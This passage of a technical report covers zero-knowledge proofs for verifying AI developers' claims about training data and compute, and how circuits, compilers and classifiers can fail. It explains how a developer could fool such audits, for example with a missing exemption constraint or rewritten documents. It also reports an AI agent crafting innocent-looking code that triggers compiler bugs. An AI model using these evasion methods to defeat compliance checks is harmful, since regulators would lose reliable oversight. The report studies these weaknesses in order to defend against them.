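The developer first commits to the dataset with a Merkle root. The auditor's random seed then selects n entries x₁ to xₙ. For each one, the circuit checks that the entry belongs to the committed dataset, which takes about 34 hashes for a dataset of ten billion documents. It then runs the classifier K, which returns 1 if it flags the entry and 0 if it does not. The proof is valid if

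p̂ ≤ τ − ε, where p̂ = (K(x₁) + … + K(xₙ)) / n

Here τ is the largest share of flagged entries that the parties allow, and ε is a margin for sampling error. The entries stay secret. If the verifier accepts, K very probably flags no more than a share τ of the whole dataset. For the proof, the category is whatever K flags, so it depends entirely on K whether the flagged entries are the ones the parties care about, such as private medical records or instructions for making weapons.

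### How many entries to sample

The developer benefits only if the sample makes the data look cleaner than they are, so the parties need to limit the error in one direction. If p is the share that K would flag in the whole dataset, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, gives

P(p − p̂ ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²)

To keep this probability at or below δ, the number of entries has to be at least

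n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of one percentage point (ε = 0.01) and a failure probability of one in a million (δ = 10⁻⁶), ln(1/δ) is about 13.816 and 2ε² is 0.0002. The sample therefore needs 69,078 entries. Other choices give the following sizes.

| Margin ε | Failure probability δ | Entries needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | One in a million | 691 |
| 1 percentage point | One in a hundred | 23,026 |
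| 1 percentage point | One in a million | 69,078 |
| 1 percentage point | 2⁻¹²⁸ | 443,615 |
| 0.1 percentage points | One in a million | About 6.9 million |

The size of the dataset does not appear in the formula, so the same sample size works for a million documents or ten billion. A margin ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many entries, but a much smaller failure probability adds comparatively few.

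The failure probability of 2⁻¹²⁸ is useful if the developer derives the seed from its own commitment instead of getting it from an auditor. The developer could then shuffle the dataset, commit again and look at the new sample as often as it liked. With a failure probability of one in a million, about a million attempts could be enough to find a misleading sample.

Proving the classifier's work on 69,078 documents is affordable. At Sable's price of 6.4 cents per request, it would cost about $4,400 for a classifier with 32 billion parameters, though the proofs would not be zero-knowledge. Proofs for a smaller classifier would cost less.

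Hoeffding's inequality requires more samples than necessary when the flagged share is close to zero. If a sample contains no flagged entries, 1,375 entries are enough to rule out a share of 1% or more with the same failure probability, because 0.99^1,375 is just under one in a million. But most classifiers flag some harmless documents, so a clean dataset will often fail this stricter test unless the developer has already filtered it with the same classifier.

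The specification also has to define what counts as an entry. In a dataset of 990 documents with 500 tokens each and 10 documents with 12,500 tokens each, the long documents make up 1% of the documents but about 20% of the text. If the claim is about the share of text, the auditor should sample tokens and have K examine the passage around each one.

### Why a larger sample cannot make two classifiers agree

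Let π be the share of entries that really contain the excluded material, a the share of those entries that the classifier catches, and b the share of harmless entries that it flags by mistake. The flagged share of the whole dataset is then

p = aπ + b(1 − π)

A larger sample brings p̂ closer to p but does not change a or b. The table shows p for three invented classifiers, each applied to every entry of a dataset, so there is no sampling error.

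| Classifier | Catches (a) | Flags by mistake (b) | Flagged share if 0% is excluded material | Flagged share if 2% is excluded material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 95% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| Lenient | 50% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| Oversensitive | 95% | 2% | 2.0% | 3.9% |

If the limit is 1.5%, a lenient classifier can pass a dataset with 2% excluded material, while an oversensitive one can fail a dataset with none. The proofs would be sound in either case. Two developers who each claim "less than 1.5% flagged" are therefore making different claims unless they used the same classifier.

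The difference is harder to see after filtering. Suppose two developers start with the same dataset, 2% of which is excluded material, and each deletes everything their own classifier flags. Both can then prove that their classifier flags nothing in the data that remains. Excluded material still makes up about 0.1% of the dataset filtered with the accurate classifier and about 1.0% of the one filtered with the lenient classifier. In a dataset of 35 trillion tokens with documents of similar length, those shares are roughly 35 billion and 350 billion tokens.

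If the parties know the error rates, they can estimate the true share from the flagged share:

π = (p − b) / (a − b)

The estimate depends on accurate values of a and b. With the oversensitive classifier and a flagged share of 3.86%, the formula gives 2.0% if b is 2%, but about 1.5% if b is 2.5%. Error rates also vary with the data. A classifier that catches 95% of the material in English may catch much less in other languages, so rates from one test set may not apply to another developer's dataset.

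A developer can also exploit a public classifier by rewriting or translating documents until they pass. The auditor could prevent this by publishing only a hash of the classifier at first, then revealing the classifier after the developer has committed to the data. The hash would stop the auditor from choosing a classifier to suit the dataset. The auditor would need a new classifier for the next developer, because the first would by then be public.

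An auditor can check how much a classifier misses by reading a random sample of the documents it did not flag. If the auditor reads 300 and finds no excluded material, they can be about 95% confident that less than 1% of the unflagged documents contain any, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. This check gives up a little secrecy because the auditor sees those 300 documents.

### When to use a rule, a classifier or a human auditor

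A written rule is the best choice when the category depends on facts already in a reliable record. For compute, these include whether a job updated weights, whether an outside customer submitted it and whether its output entered a training set. For data, they include a document's source, date and licence. A classifier cannot tell from a book's text whether the developer had permission to use it, so a claim about permission needs a rule that refers to licence records.

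A classifier is suitable when a category depends on content and there are too many items for people to read. The parties should fix its version, publish its error rates on a common test set and choose a limit that accounts for those rates. A classifier is poorly suited to claims that use the word "none", because it will miss some material and an adversary can look for what it misses.

Human auditors should classify activities when the category depends on purpose or likely use and a few activities account for much of the total. At most 1,000 jobs in a reporting period can each use 0.1% or more of a company's compute, so auditors could read the code for every large job that the company wants to exempt. They would need access to the company's secrets. Two auditors might still disagree, so written decisions on past cases should guide later ones.

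For capabilities compute, the parties can combine these methods by counting every job unless it has an exemption. If job i used hᵢ chip-hours and its chip type has conversion ratio rᵢ, the circuit would calculate

capabilities share = Σ hᵢrᵢ(1 − eᵢ) / Σ hᵢrᵢ

where eᵢ is 1 if a published rule exempts the job or an auditor has signed an exemption for it, and 0 otherwise. The circuit can check the signatures without revealing the jobs. An AI classifier could handle exemptions for small jobs, as long as their combined compute stays below a fixed limit and auditors check a random sample. A company that fails to explain a job would then have to count it, so doubtful cases would produce the false positives that Westover and Sheffield consider the safer error.

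## Specifying, testing and comparing proofs

The inclusion rule, counting formula and list of exemptions that the parties agree on are only text. Programmers at different companies have to turn that text into circuits, and a verifier then has to decide whether two accepted proofs mean the same thing. Both tasks require a claim specification, the full published definition of a claim. Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025) note in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* that every audit needs a predefined baseline. The claim specification can serve as that baseline for a cryptographic proof.

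### What a claim specification contains

The table shows the contents of a specification for an invented compute claim.

| Part | Example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal wording | "Cumulative training compute below 10^26 operations", with the law and its date | Nobody can tell which legal duty the proof supports |
| Relation | The commitment matches the list of jobs, and the weighted sum is below T | Two programmers interpret the wording differently |
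| Public inputs | The commitment, T, the weights, the cut-off date | The developer chooses a convenient limit |
| Number format and rounding | Whole units of 10^15 FLOP, with each job rounded up | Small jobs disappear from the total |
| Reference code | A short program that computes the total from an open list | Programmers guess how to treat unusual records |
| Test cases | Lists that must pass and lists that must fail | A missing constraint goes unnoticed |
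| Version number | 2.1 | Old and new definitions have the same label |
| Circuit identifier | A hash of the verification key or compiled program | The verifier checks the proof against another circuit |

The specification should treat any conflict between the legal wording and the relation as an error that its editors must correct in a new version.

The choice of public inputs can make a sound proof worthless. *SoK* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger et al., 2024), a survey of faults in real proof systems, mentions circuits that keep a value private when it should be public. If T were private, a developer could set it to 10^30 and truthfully prove that the total is below T.

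Rounding matters when a project consists of many small jobs. Suppose a developer runs a million jobs of 9 × 10^19 FLOP each, or 9 × 10^25 FLOP in total. If the specification counts in units of 10^20 FLOP and rounds each job down, the recorded total is zero. If it counts in units of 10^15 FLOP and rounds each job up, rounding adds at most 10^21 FLOP, or 0.001% of a 10^26 FLOP limit. For an upper limit, the specification should always round up, because the developer decides how to divide the work into jobs.

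Reference code settles cases that a formula leaves open, such as an empty list or two records for one job. It works on unencrypted records and doesn't need to be fast, so it can be written for readability.

The circuit identifier connects the specification to the proofs. In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the proof-checking program is public and works for every model, while each developer's training specification is a private input. All developers could therefore use the same identifier, and a regulator would need only one program examined. If the model's architecture is built into the circuit, each architecture has its own key, and the specification needs a list of approved keys.

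*SoK* (Kolozyan, Sorger and colleagues, 2026), a later survey of security tools for these proofs, recommends that specifications be versioned and machine-checkable. It also recommends that the people who define a protocol's purpose and those who assess its security own and review the specification together. For a governance claim, that would mean lawyers or regulators working with cryptographers.

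### How a circuit can depart from its specification

Proof systems only add and multiply, so the prover often computes a value outside the circuit and supplies it as a hint for the circuit to check. To show that X is not zero, for example, the prover supplies a number H and the circuit checks that X · H = 1, which no H can satisfy if X is zero. The programmer has to write both the code that computes H and the constraint that checks it. If the constraint is missing, the circuit is under-constrained, and a dishonest prover can supply any value, even though an honest one still supplies the right value.

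In a compute claim, this could happen with the exemption flag e, which is 1 for an exempt job and 0 for any other. The circuit adds a(1 − e) for a job of size a. It also needs the constraint

e(1 − e) = 0

because only 0 and 1 satisfy it. Suppose the programmer leaves it out, and the developer has jobs of 70, 20 and 45 units, none of them exempt. If the developer sets e = 2 for the last job, it contributes −45 and the total falls from 135 to 45. The verifier accepts a proof that the total is below 100. If the circuit asks for an auditor's signature only when e is 1, that check won't catch the trick.

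Zcash, a cryptocurrency that hides the amounts and parties in its private transactions, had a fault of this kind for four years. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-ww9q-8r59-xv46* (2026), one step of Zcash's Orchard circuit multiplies a point on an elliptic curve by a secret number. The circuit checked that the point was the same in every round of the calculation, but not that it was the right point. A dishonest user could therefore spend the same money repeatedly. The code went live on 31 May 2022, and a researcher found the fault on 29 May 2026.

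There is no evidence that anyone exploited the fault, but no one can rule it out from the transaction records, because the proofs hide the values that would distinguish a double-spend from an honest transaction. Zcash limited the possible damage by separately counting the money entering and leaving each pool. A regulator who relies on compute proofs would have the same problem after discovering a faulty circuit, and could use independent meters as the separate count.

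### How common these faults are, and which ones tools find

Chaliasos and colleagues collected 141 faults reported between 2018 and 2024, mostly in security audits. Of these, 99 were in circuits, 23 in the code of the proof system, 13 in the surrounding application and 6 in the tools that compile circuits. Of the 99 circuit faults, 95 were under-constrained circuits, one was an over-constrained circuit and three were errors in computing the values.

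Kolozyan and colleagues ran six automatic tools on 70 real circuit faults, including some from the earlier survey. They tested the faulty code on its own and, for the 56 cases that still compiled, as part of the complete project. The table gives the number of faults that at least one tool found.

| Cause | Circuit faults in the 2024 survey | Found in isolated code | Found in whole projects |
|---|---|---|---|
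| Logic wrongly translated into constraints | 34 | 9 of 18 | 3 of 13 |
| Missing constraint on an input | 25 | 10 of 22 | 3 of 18 |
| Value assigned but not constrained | 14 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 5 |
| Unsafe reuse of a circuit | 9 | 4 of 10 | 2 of 7 |
| Errors in finite-field arithmetic | 8 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Poor circuit design | 4 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Specification wrongly implemented | No separate category | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
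| Other | 5 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Total | 99 | 32 of 70 (45.7%) | 11 of 56 (19.6%) |

These counts cover the mistakes people have found and do not measure what share of circuits contain them. All six tools analyse circuits in one language, Circom, and Kolozyan and colleagues did not measure how often the tools raise false alarms. Even so, a clean result from an automatic tool is weak evidence that a large circuit is correct.

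The tools mainly check for circuits that allow two different outputs for the same input. They do not test whether an output is the one a law requires. A circuit that leaves synthetic data out of the total, like Developer B's in the earlier example, gives exactly one output for each list, so a search for multiple outputs would not flag it. Finding the omission requires comparing the circuit with the specification.

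### Faults in virtual machines and compilers

A provable virtual machine lets programmers use an ordinary language such as Rust instead of writing constraints by hand, because its circuit proves that a processor executed the program correctly. However, a fault in the machine can affect every claim that uses it. In *Arguzz*, Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis (2025) tested six of these machines with automatically generated programs whose correct output they knew, and deliberately introduced errors into the runs. They found eleven bugs in three of the machines. One of the bugs, in a machine that auditors had already examined, earned a $50,000 reward. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) reports another 14 previously unknown faults, all of which the maintainers have confirmed and fixed.

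The compiler is a less obvious risk, because the proof covers the compiled program while reviewers read the source code. *Proving the Wrong Program* (Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson, 2026) collects 88 known bugs that make compilers produce wrong code. Of these, 48 led to a wrong output on SP1, a widely used provable virtual machine, which would prove that output as readily as a correct one.

Such bugs rarely affect existing programs by accident. Tan and colleagues compiled 13 programs from 10 SP1 projects with both faulty and corrected compilers. In 447 of the 552 combinations that compiled, the compiled programs were identical byte for byte, and the other 105 showed no difference in behaviour.

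But an attacker can trigger the bugs on purpose. An AI agent searched for harmless-looking code changes that would expose a known bug, at a median cost of about $40 per project, and succeeded in 11 of 20 projects. In one project, a photo editor, the compiled program could commit to the original picture as if it were the darkened version. The changed source code was correct, so neither a human reviewer nor a formal proof about the source would have found anything wrong.

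A specification should therefore name the exact compiler version and build settings along with the circuit identifier, so that anyone can rebuild the program and check that the identifier matches. The specification's editors should also track newly reported bugs in that compiler, as Tan and colleagues recommend for projects that use provable virtual machines.

### Conformance tests

A conformance test checks a circuit against cases with known answers. For a claim that a total is below 100, the specification could include the following cases.

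| Test case | Required result | Mistake it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 70, 20 and 9 units | Accept | A circuit that is too strict |
| 70, 20 and 10 units | Reject | "At most 100" instead of "below 100" |
| 70, 20 and 45 units, the last for synthetic data | Reject | A missing category |
| Two amounts that add up to more than the field's prime | Reject | A sum that wraps around |
| 70, 20 and 45 units, with e = 2 for the last | Reject | An exemption flag without its constraint |
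| 70, 20 and 5 units, with a commitment to 70, 20 and 45 | Reject | A list that the circuit does not tie to the commitment |

The cases a circuit must reject are more important than those it must accept, since a circuit with no constraints would pass every acceptance test. The rejection cases are also harder to run. zkSecurity's *Audit of Zcash* (2026) explains that an honest prover always makes the supplied values agree, so ordinary tests cannot reveal that a constraint is missing. The tester has to bypass the normal proving program and give the circuit false intermediate values directly.

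zkSecurity did this with a component that Orchard uses. The auditors passed one secret number to two multiplications and then altered the intermediate values. The circuit accepted a result in which the first multiplication used 5 and the second used 11. Orchard does not rely on the two numbers being equal, but another circuit might. For example, a compute circuit could use a job's size once in the total and again in the share spent on safety. Without a constraint between the two copies, a developer could give the job two sizes.

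A common specification can supply the job lists and expected results, but not all the forged intermediate values, because intermediate values differ between circuits. It can instead require each programmer to publish tests that alter every value the prover supplies. The parties could also commission two independent circuits and run both on millions of random lists. Any disagreement would reveal a mistake in one circuit or an ambiguity in the specification.

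### Formal verification

Tests can cover only some of the possible cases. Formal verification uses a proof-checking program such as Lean to show that a circuit matches its relation in every case. Let R(x, w) be the relation for public inputs x and secret data w, and let v be the intermediate values. The proof has to establish both directions:

- Soundness: if the circuit accepts x, w and v, then R(x, w) holds.
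- Completeness: if R(x, w) holds, some v exists for which the circuit accepts x, w and v.

Proving soundness rules out missing constraints, and proving completeness rules out constraints that would reject an honest developer. After Zcash's developers corrected the Orchard circuit, zkSecurity proved both properties for a Lean version of it. Two consultants did this with help from AI during a one-week audit that also covered other code. A circuit that adds up compute is much simpler, so verifying it should be affordable.

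The Lean proof has an important limitation, which zkSecurity acknowledges: the consultants did not mechanically check that their translation of the circuit matched the deployed code. One hashing component gives the prover too much freedom when its input is empty, but the AI-written Lean version requires at least one piece of input, so the proof does not reveal the fault. Orchard never hashes an empty input, so the fault does not affect it.

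*Formally Verifying the Zcash Orchard Cryptographic Stack* illustrates the same gap. It presents a Lean proof that the multiplication method in the faulty Orchard component gives the correct result. The proof covers a mathematical model of the method but not the program, which was missing a constraint.

Claims about verification can also sound broader than they are. In October 2025 Succinct Labs announced work to formally verify all the core components of SP1 Hypercube, its provable virtual machine. Gunton (2026) writes in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that this work established strong security properties for certain parts of the system. Kolozyan and colleagues found no provable virtual machine with end-to-end verification. They add that Lean will accept a proof of a badly stated theorem, even though such a proof shows nothing useful.

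Regulators can reduce both risks by using the specification's relation as the theorem and by requiring that a tool extract the constraints from the deployed circuit. Even a verified circuit relies on the proof system underneath. Tan and colleagues report that the payment protocol Payy lost about $1.9 million through a forged withdrawal in September 2026 because of a bug in the proof system, although its circuit was correct.

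### Comparing two proofs

Once the circuits match their specifications, a verifier can compare two proofs. The procedure below is a proposal derived from the arithmetic of compute totals, not an established standard.

1. Check that each proof verifies against an identifier in its specification, and that both concern the same kind of subject, such as a single checkpoint or a whole model.
2. If the specification and version are the same, compare the published results directly.
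3. If they differ, compare the weights that the two inclusion rules give to each activity. If one rule never gives a lower weight than the other, a limit proved under it also holds under the other.
4. If each rule gives some activity a higher weight than the other does, neither proof implies the other at the same limit. Ask for a new proof.

A verifier who compares two developers' proven upper limits can't tell which developer used more compute unless they publish their totals. If Developer A proves a total below 100 and Developer B proves one below 120, A may still have used more, since A's true total could be 99 and B's could be 5.

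The third step follows from a short proof. Let aᵢ be the compute used for activity i, and let wᵢ and vᵢ be its weights under two rules. Suppose wᵢ ≥ vᵢ for every activity. No amount aᵢ is negative, so

F_w − F_v = Σ (wᵢ − vᵢ)aᵢ ≥ 0

and therefore F_v ≤ F_w. If F_w < T, then F_v < T as well.

The reverse does not follow if wᵢ > vᵢ for some activity. Take a project that consists only of this activity, in an amount for which

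vᵢaᵢ < T ≤ wᵢaᵢ

This project is below the limit under the second rule but not under the first. If each rule gives some activity a higher weight than the other rule does, there is also a project that is below the limit under the first rule but not under the second, which proves the fourth step.

The table applies the procedure to some published rules for counting training compute, assuming the same limit and way of counting operations for each.

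| Proved under | Wanted under | Does the limit carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| European cumulative total | European total for weight updates only | Yes | The cumulative total includes everything in the narrower one |
| European total for weight updates only | European cumulative total | No | Private synthetic data may add too much |
| European cumulative total | SB 53, read literally | No | SB 53 may count recomputed activations |
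| European cumulative total | Rule by Casper and colleagues | No | Their rule also counts teachers and abandoned branches |
| Rule by Casper and colleagues | European cumulative total | No | Their rule can exempt safety training |

The last result holds even though the rule by Casper and colleagues gave by far the largest total for the worked project, because a rule that gives a larger total for one project can give a smaller total for another. If a developer uses 90 units on pre-training, 12 on teaching the model to refuse harmful requests, and none on other activities, the European rule gives 102. The rule by Casper and colleagues gives 90 if the refusal training qualifies for the exemption.

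A weaker comparison is sometimes possible. If vᵢ is never more than k times wᵢ, then F_w < T implies F_v < kT. For example, a rule that counts each multiply-add as two operations gives at most twice the total of a rule that counts it as one. A proof that the total is below 5 × 10^25 under the second rule therefore implies that it is below 10^26 under the first. This method fails if the rule used in the proof gives no weight to an activity that the other rule counts.

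The direction reverses for minimum requirements. If a developer proves that it used at least 100 units for safety under a narrow definition, it also meets that minimum under any broader one. A proof that a share of compute is within a cap also holds under a second rule if that rule never gives a larger numerator or a smaller denominator than the rule used in the proof.

The same logic applies to evaluations. A score that counts time-outs as successes is never lower than one that counts them as failures, so a score below 10% under the first rule implies a score below 10% under the second. Two trained classifiers usually can't be compared this way, because each flags some documents that the other misses.

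### Committing to itemised amounts

Instead of agreeing on one total, jurisdictions could agree on a list of items and let each choose its own weights. Casper and colleagues recommend that developers produce itemised, auditable reports of their costs and compute, with a justification for every estimate and exemption. A developer could commit to each amount in such a report without publishing it:

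Cᵢ = Com(aᵢ; rᵢ)

Some commitments can be added together without opening them. Zcash uses this property to check that the amounts in a private transaction balance, and *Formally Verifying the Zcash Orchard Cryptographic Stack* includes a proof of it. For whole-number weights, it follows that

w₁C₁ + … + wₙCₙ = Com(w₁a₁ + … + wₙaₙ; w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ)

Anyone can compute the left side from public values. The developer then has to prove that the number hidden in this combined commitment is below the limit. It must also prove once that every amount is non-negative and small enough not to wrap around. The use of such commitments for compute totals is inferred from these two ideas and needs a working trial before anyone relies on it.

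In the earlier example of bilateral agreements, countries X and Z both use a limit of 100, but only Z counts synthetic data. Developer B could use a single set of commitments for both countries.

| Committed item | Secret amount | Weight in X | Weight in Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 70 | 1 | 1 |
| Fine-tuning | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Synthetic data | 45 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted sum | | 90 | 135 |
| Can Developer B prove a sum below 100? | | Yes | No |

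Ten countries could then each publish a list of weights instead of negotiating up to 45 bilateral definitions. All of them could use the same circuit, so an auditor would need to examine it only once. A country could also change its weights without asking developers to measure anything again.

The items still need common definitions. If one country counts only unpublished synthetic data and another counts all synthetic data, the list needs separate items for published and unpublished data. Each additional yes-or-no distinction can double the number of items, so five distinctions could produce 32 items. Negotiators would still argue about how to define each distinction, but they would no longer have to agree on which items count.

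Some rules cannot be written as a weighted sum. A law may count a teacher model only if that model passed a threshold, or ignore minor techniques only while they stay below a certain share. The circuit can check such conditions, but each one needs its own relation and tests.

A job missing from the list is missing from every country's total, so itemised commitments do not solve incomplete records. The parties could require all items at a site, including idle time and work for customers, to add up to an independent meter reading. The developer could then hide a job only by assigning it to the wrong item, and an auditor can check for this by sampling.

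Itemised commitments can also reveal more than intended. If Developer B published its exact sums for both countries, anyone could subtract 90 from 135 and learn how much compute it had used on synthetic data. Enough different sums would reveal every item. Developers should therefore prove only that each sum is below its limit, and jurisdictions should avoid testing many limits on the same items.

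### When the definition changes

Casper and colleagues recommend revising thresholds and accounting standards regularly, for example every three or six months. If they were revised every six months, a model in use for three years would be subject to six revisions. Proofs would lose much of their value if every revision made earlier proofs useless, so each new version should state what happens to proofs made under the previous one.

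| Change | What an old proof still establishes | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer wording, same relation | The claim | Nothing |
| Some weights fall and none rise, or the limit rises | The old claim and the new one | Nothing |
| Some weights rise, or the limit falls | Only the old claim, in general | Prove the new claim |
| The circuit had a missing constraint | Nothing reliable | Prove the claim again with a corrected circuit |
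| The compiler had a bug | The claim, if a corrected compiler produces the same program | Rebuild the program and compare the two |

The version number can give readers a first indication of whether results have changed. Its first part could change whenever any possible case gets a different result, and its second part when the editors only clarify the text or improve the code. The editors should compare the complete relations, not just the weights, because a law can also add or remove a separate condition, as New York's did for distilled models.

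A corrected circuit has a new verification key even when the claim is unchanged. When Zcash fixed the Orchard fault, the whole network had to switch to new rules, and emergency rules blocked all Orchard transactions until it did. According to the GitHub Advisory Database, the software now keeps both keys and labels the earlier one as insecure, so it checks each proof against the key for its period. The Block's *Zcash activates Ironwood upgrade, launching new shielded pool after Orchard vulnerability* reports that Zcash later opened a new pool with the corrected circuit, after a proposal to make the money supply verifiable again.

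An AI regulator should likewise keep old keys for the historical record but stop accepting them as evidence of compliance. A regulator deals with only a few known developers and can ask each of them to prove a claim again. Developers can do so only if they have kept the necessary records:

- the amounts behind each commitment, with the random numbers and signatures
- the original job logs, in case a new definition divides an item in two
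- the source code, compiler and build settings for the circuit
- for claims about training steps, the data and whatever is needed to repeat those steps exactly

The last item takes up the most space. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose storing the weights at every step but deleting older copies as training continues. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, one copy takes about 810 gigabytes, so 100 steps take 81 terabytes. Keeping every copy from a run of 100,000 steps would take 81 petabytes. The developer could instead keep occasional checkpoints and repeat the training from one of them. This requires the state of the optimiser and the data loader, the random seeds, the numerical precision and the exact order of the additions. The developer must commit to these records during training, or it could later replay a different run.

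Random numbers are the easiest of these records to store, since each takes up only a few dozen bytes. They are also the worst to lose, because without the random number the developer can no longer prove anything about the committed data. The developer could commit to the same list again, but a verifier would have no cryptographic evidence that the new list matched the old one.

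## How standards bodies settle contested definitions

Companies and governments already calculate figures about themselves that outsiders have to compare, such as carbon emissions and plutonium stocks. The bodies that define these figures have had to decide which activities to include, whose total each activity counts toward, and how an outsider can check a figure without seeing all the information behind it. Some of their answers would suit claims about AI, and their failures are at least as useful to study.

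### Greenhouse gases from purchased electricity

Companies usually base their emissions reports on the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a set of standards from the World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development. The protocol's Corporate Standard divides emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers sources that the company owns or controls, scope 2 covers the electricity, steam, heating and cooling it buys, and scope 3 covers everything else in its value chain. A company that follows the Corporate Standard must report scopes 1 and 2 but may leave out scope 3.

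One tonne of carbon dioxide can appear in several companies' reports, because a power station's scope 1 emissions are also its customers' scope 2 emissions. This is a problem only if someone adds different companies' scopes together. The same reasoning supports stating a teacher model's compute next to its student's total rather than including it in that total.

Emissions from purchased electricity were harder to settle. All the power on a grid mixes, so a factory with a wind farm contract receives the same current as its neighbour. One side wanted reports to reflect the contract, and the other the grid. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol's Scope 2 Guidance of 2015 requires both figures wherever such contracts are available. Suppose a company uses 100,000 megawatt-hours on a grid that emits 0.40 tonnes per megawatt-hour, and buys wind farm certificates for 80,000 of them. If unclaimed power emits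 0.45 tonnes per megawatt-hour, the company reports 40,000 tonnes based on the grid and 9,000 tonnes based on its contracts.

- Location-based: 100,000 × 0.40 = 40,000 tonnes
- Market-based: 20,000 × 0.45 = 9,000 tonnes

A reader who saw only one of these figures could misjudge the other by a factor of more than four. Reporting both did not end the dispute, because companies can choose which figure their climate targets refer to. Bjørn, Lloyd and colleagues (2022), in *Renewable energy certificates threaten the integrity of corporate science-based targets*, estimated that on existing trends 42% of the scope 2 reductions that companies had promised would not happen in the real world, because buying a certificate was unlikely to make anyone build another wind farm. The Corporate Standard also leaves outside verification optional, although some laws now require it. In October 2025 the Protocol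 opened a consultation on stricter market-based rules that would require a certificate to match the hour and region in which the company used the power.

### Comparable benchmark results

MLCommons, a consortium of chipmakers, cloud companies and researchers, runs the MLPerf benchmarks. MLPerf Training measures how long a computer system takes to train a model to a set quality. The competitors had to agree on when the clock runs and what they may change. The measured time excludes some preparation, such as reformatting the data, and model initialisation up to a cap. In the "closed" division, everyone trains the same model and may adjust only certain settings. Competitors who want to change more can enter the "open" division, where results are less comparable.

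Training times vary by chance, so each competitor must repeat the run a fixed number of times. The result is the average after dropping the fastest and slowest runs. If five runs take 20, 22, 23, 24 and 31 minutes, the result is 23 minutes, and the competitor cannot advertise 20. Registering every run of a safety evaluation also guards against reporting only the best one.

Software and competitors both check entries before MLCommons publishes the results. A script checks the logs and compares them with reference runs, since a system that needs far fewer training steps than the reference has probably changed the task. Competitors then inspect each other's code. They may also adopt better settings from a rival's entry and run again, which reduces the advantage of whoever had the resources to search longest for good settings.

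Competitors still have a reason to tune their systems to the test. MLPerf bans software that recognises a benchmark and treats it specially, but such software can be hard to spot. In 2024 the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, an older benchmark body, marked more than 2,600 published processor results as non-compliant because Intel's compiler had used advance knowledge of one test program. Mutual inspection also depends on competitors gaining from catching each other's violations. AI developers under a compute limit would still be rivals, but they would all benefit from a lenient rule for counting compute, so they would be unlikely to defend a strict one.

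### A significant quantity of plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", which its Safeguards Glossary defines as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which somebody could possibly make a bomb. The quantity is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. These amounts allow for material lost during manufacture.

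Critics consider the IAEA's 8 kg figure for plutonium too high. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kg, and in the 1990s Cochran and Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council argued for about 1 kg. The IAEA has kept its figure for decades. A lower one would require more frequent or more precise inspections, so the figure reflects what inspectors can achieve as well as the physics.

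To check a plant, inspectors compare its accounts with their own measurements and calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Nuclear inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor a plant between visits, and they compare the amount of material in its records with the amount measured. The difference should be close to zero, but measurement errors grow with the size of the plant. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten times the 8 kg defined as a significant quantity. By 1994, about 70 kg of plutonium had built up inside the equipment at a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, where the operator could not measure it accurately. Inspectors cannot reliably tell whether a threshold has been crossed if it is much smaller than the measurement error. For the same reason, a compute proof needs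 an exact counting formula rather than an estimate with a 30% margin.

A more serious failure came to light in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors had found the country's declared material in order, but they then discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, which showed that Iraq's accounts were correct but incomplete. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access in states that accept it. The IAEA now checks separately whether a declaration is correct and whether it is complete. A proof about a committed list of training jobs can help show that the list is correct, but showing that it is complete requires a separate system, like the one the IAEA had to add.

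### Test cases for cryptographic modules

The closest precedent for conformance tests comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards. NIST and a Canadian agency validate the cryptographic components that federal bodies may use. For each algorithm, a NIST server sends inputs to the vendor's implementation and compares the returned values with the correct ones. An accredited laboratory then examines the whole component, and the certificate names its exact version and the environment it ran in.

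The dispute is over what counts as the module. A vendor may submit one small library and then advertise a whole phone as "validated", although the certificate covers only the library. A claim about one model can mislead in the same way if customers use a system of several models.

Two failures involved the same random number generator, Dual_EC_DRBG. In 2013 the developers of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, reported a bug that made their validated version of it unusable in practice, even though that version had passed all the official tests. The other failure was in the standard. The National Security Agency supplied two of the algorithm's constants, and whoever chose them could have kept a secret that made the output predictable. An implementation that passed every test would still have had this weakness. NIST advised against the algorithm in 2013 and later removed it.

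Certifying a specific version also creates a problem when a vendor repairs a security fault. The repair changes the module, and the certificate may not cover the new version until a laboratory has reviewed it. Some users have therefore had to choose between a validated module with a known fault and a repaired one without a certificate. A standards body for AI claims would need a fast procedure for reviewing corrected circuits, so that developers have no incentive to keep using faulty ones.

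### Leases and machine-readable accounts

A precise threshold can shape the behaviour it is used to measure, as in lease accounting. Under a US standard from 1976, a company had to put a lease on its balance sheet if it met any of several tests, one of which was that the present value of the payments reached 90% of the asset's value. A company leasing a $100 million aircraft could agree to payments worth $89 million and, if the lease met none of the other tests, report no debt for it. The International Accounting Standards Board estimated in 2016 that listed companies had about $3.3 trillion in lease commitments, more than 85% of which did not appear on their balance sheets.

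Since 2019, the Board's standard IFRS 16 has required companies to report almost all leases on their balance sheets, except those of 12 months or less and those for low-value items. Companies no longer gain anything by setting a lease at 89% to stay under a 90% threshold, though they can still try to present a contract as a service instead of a lease.

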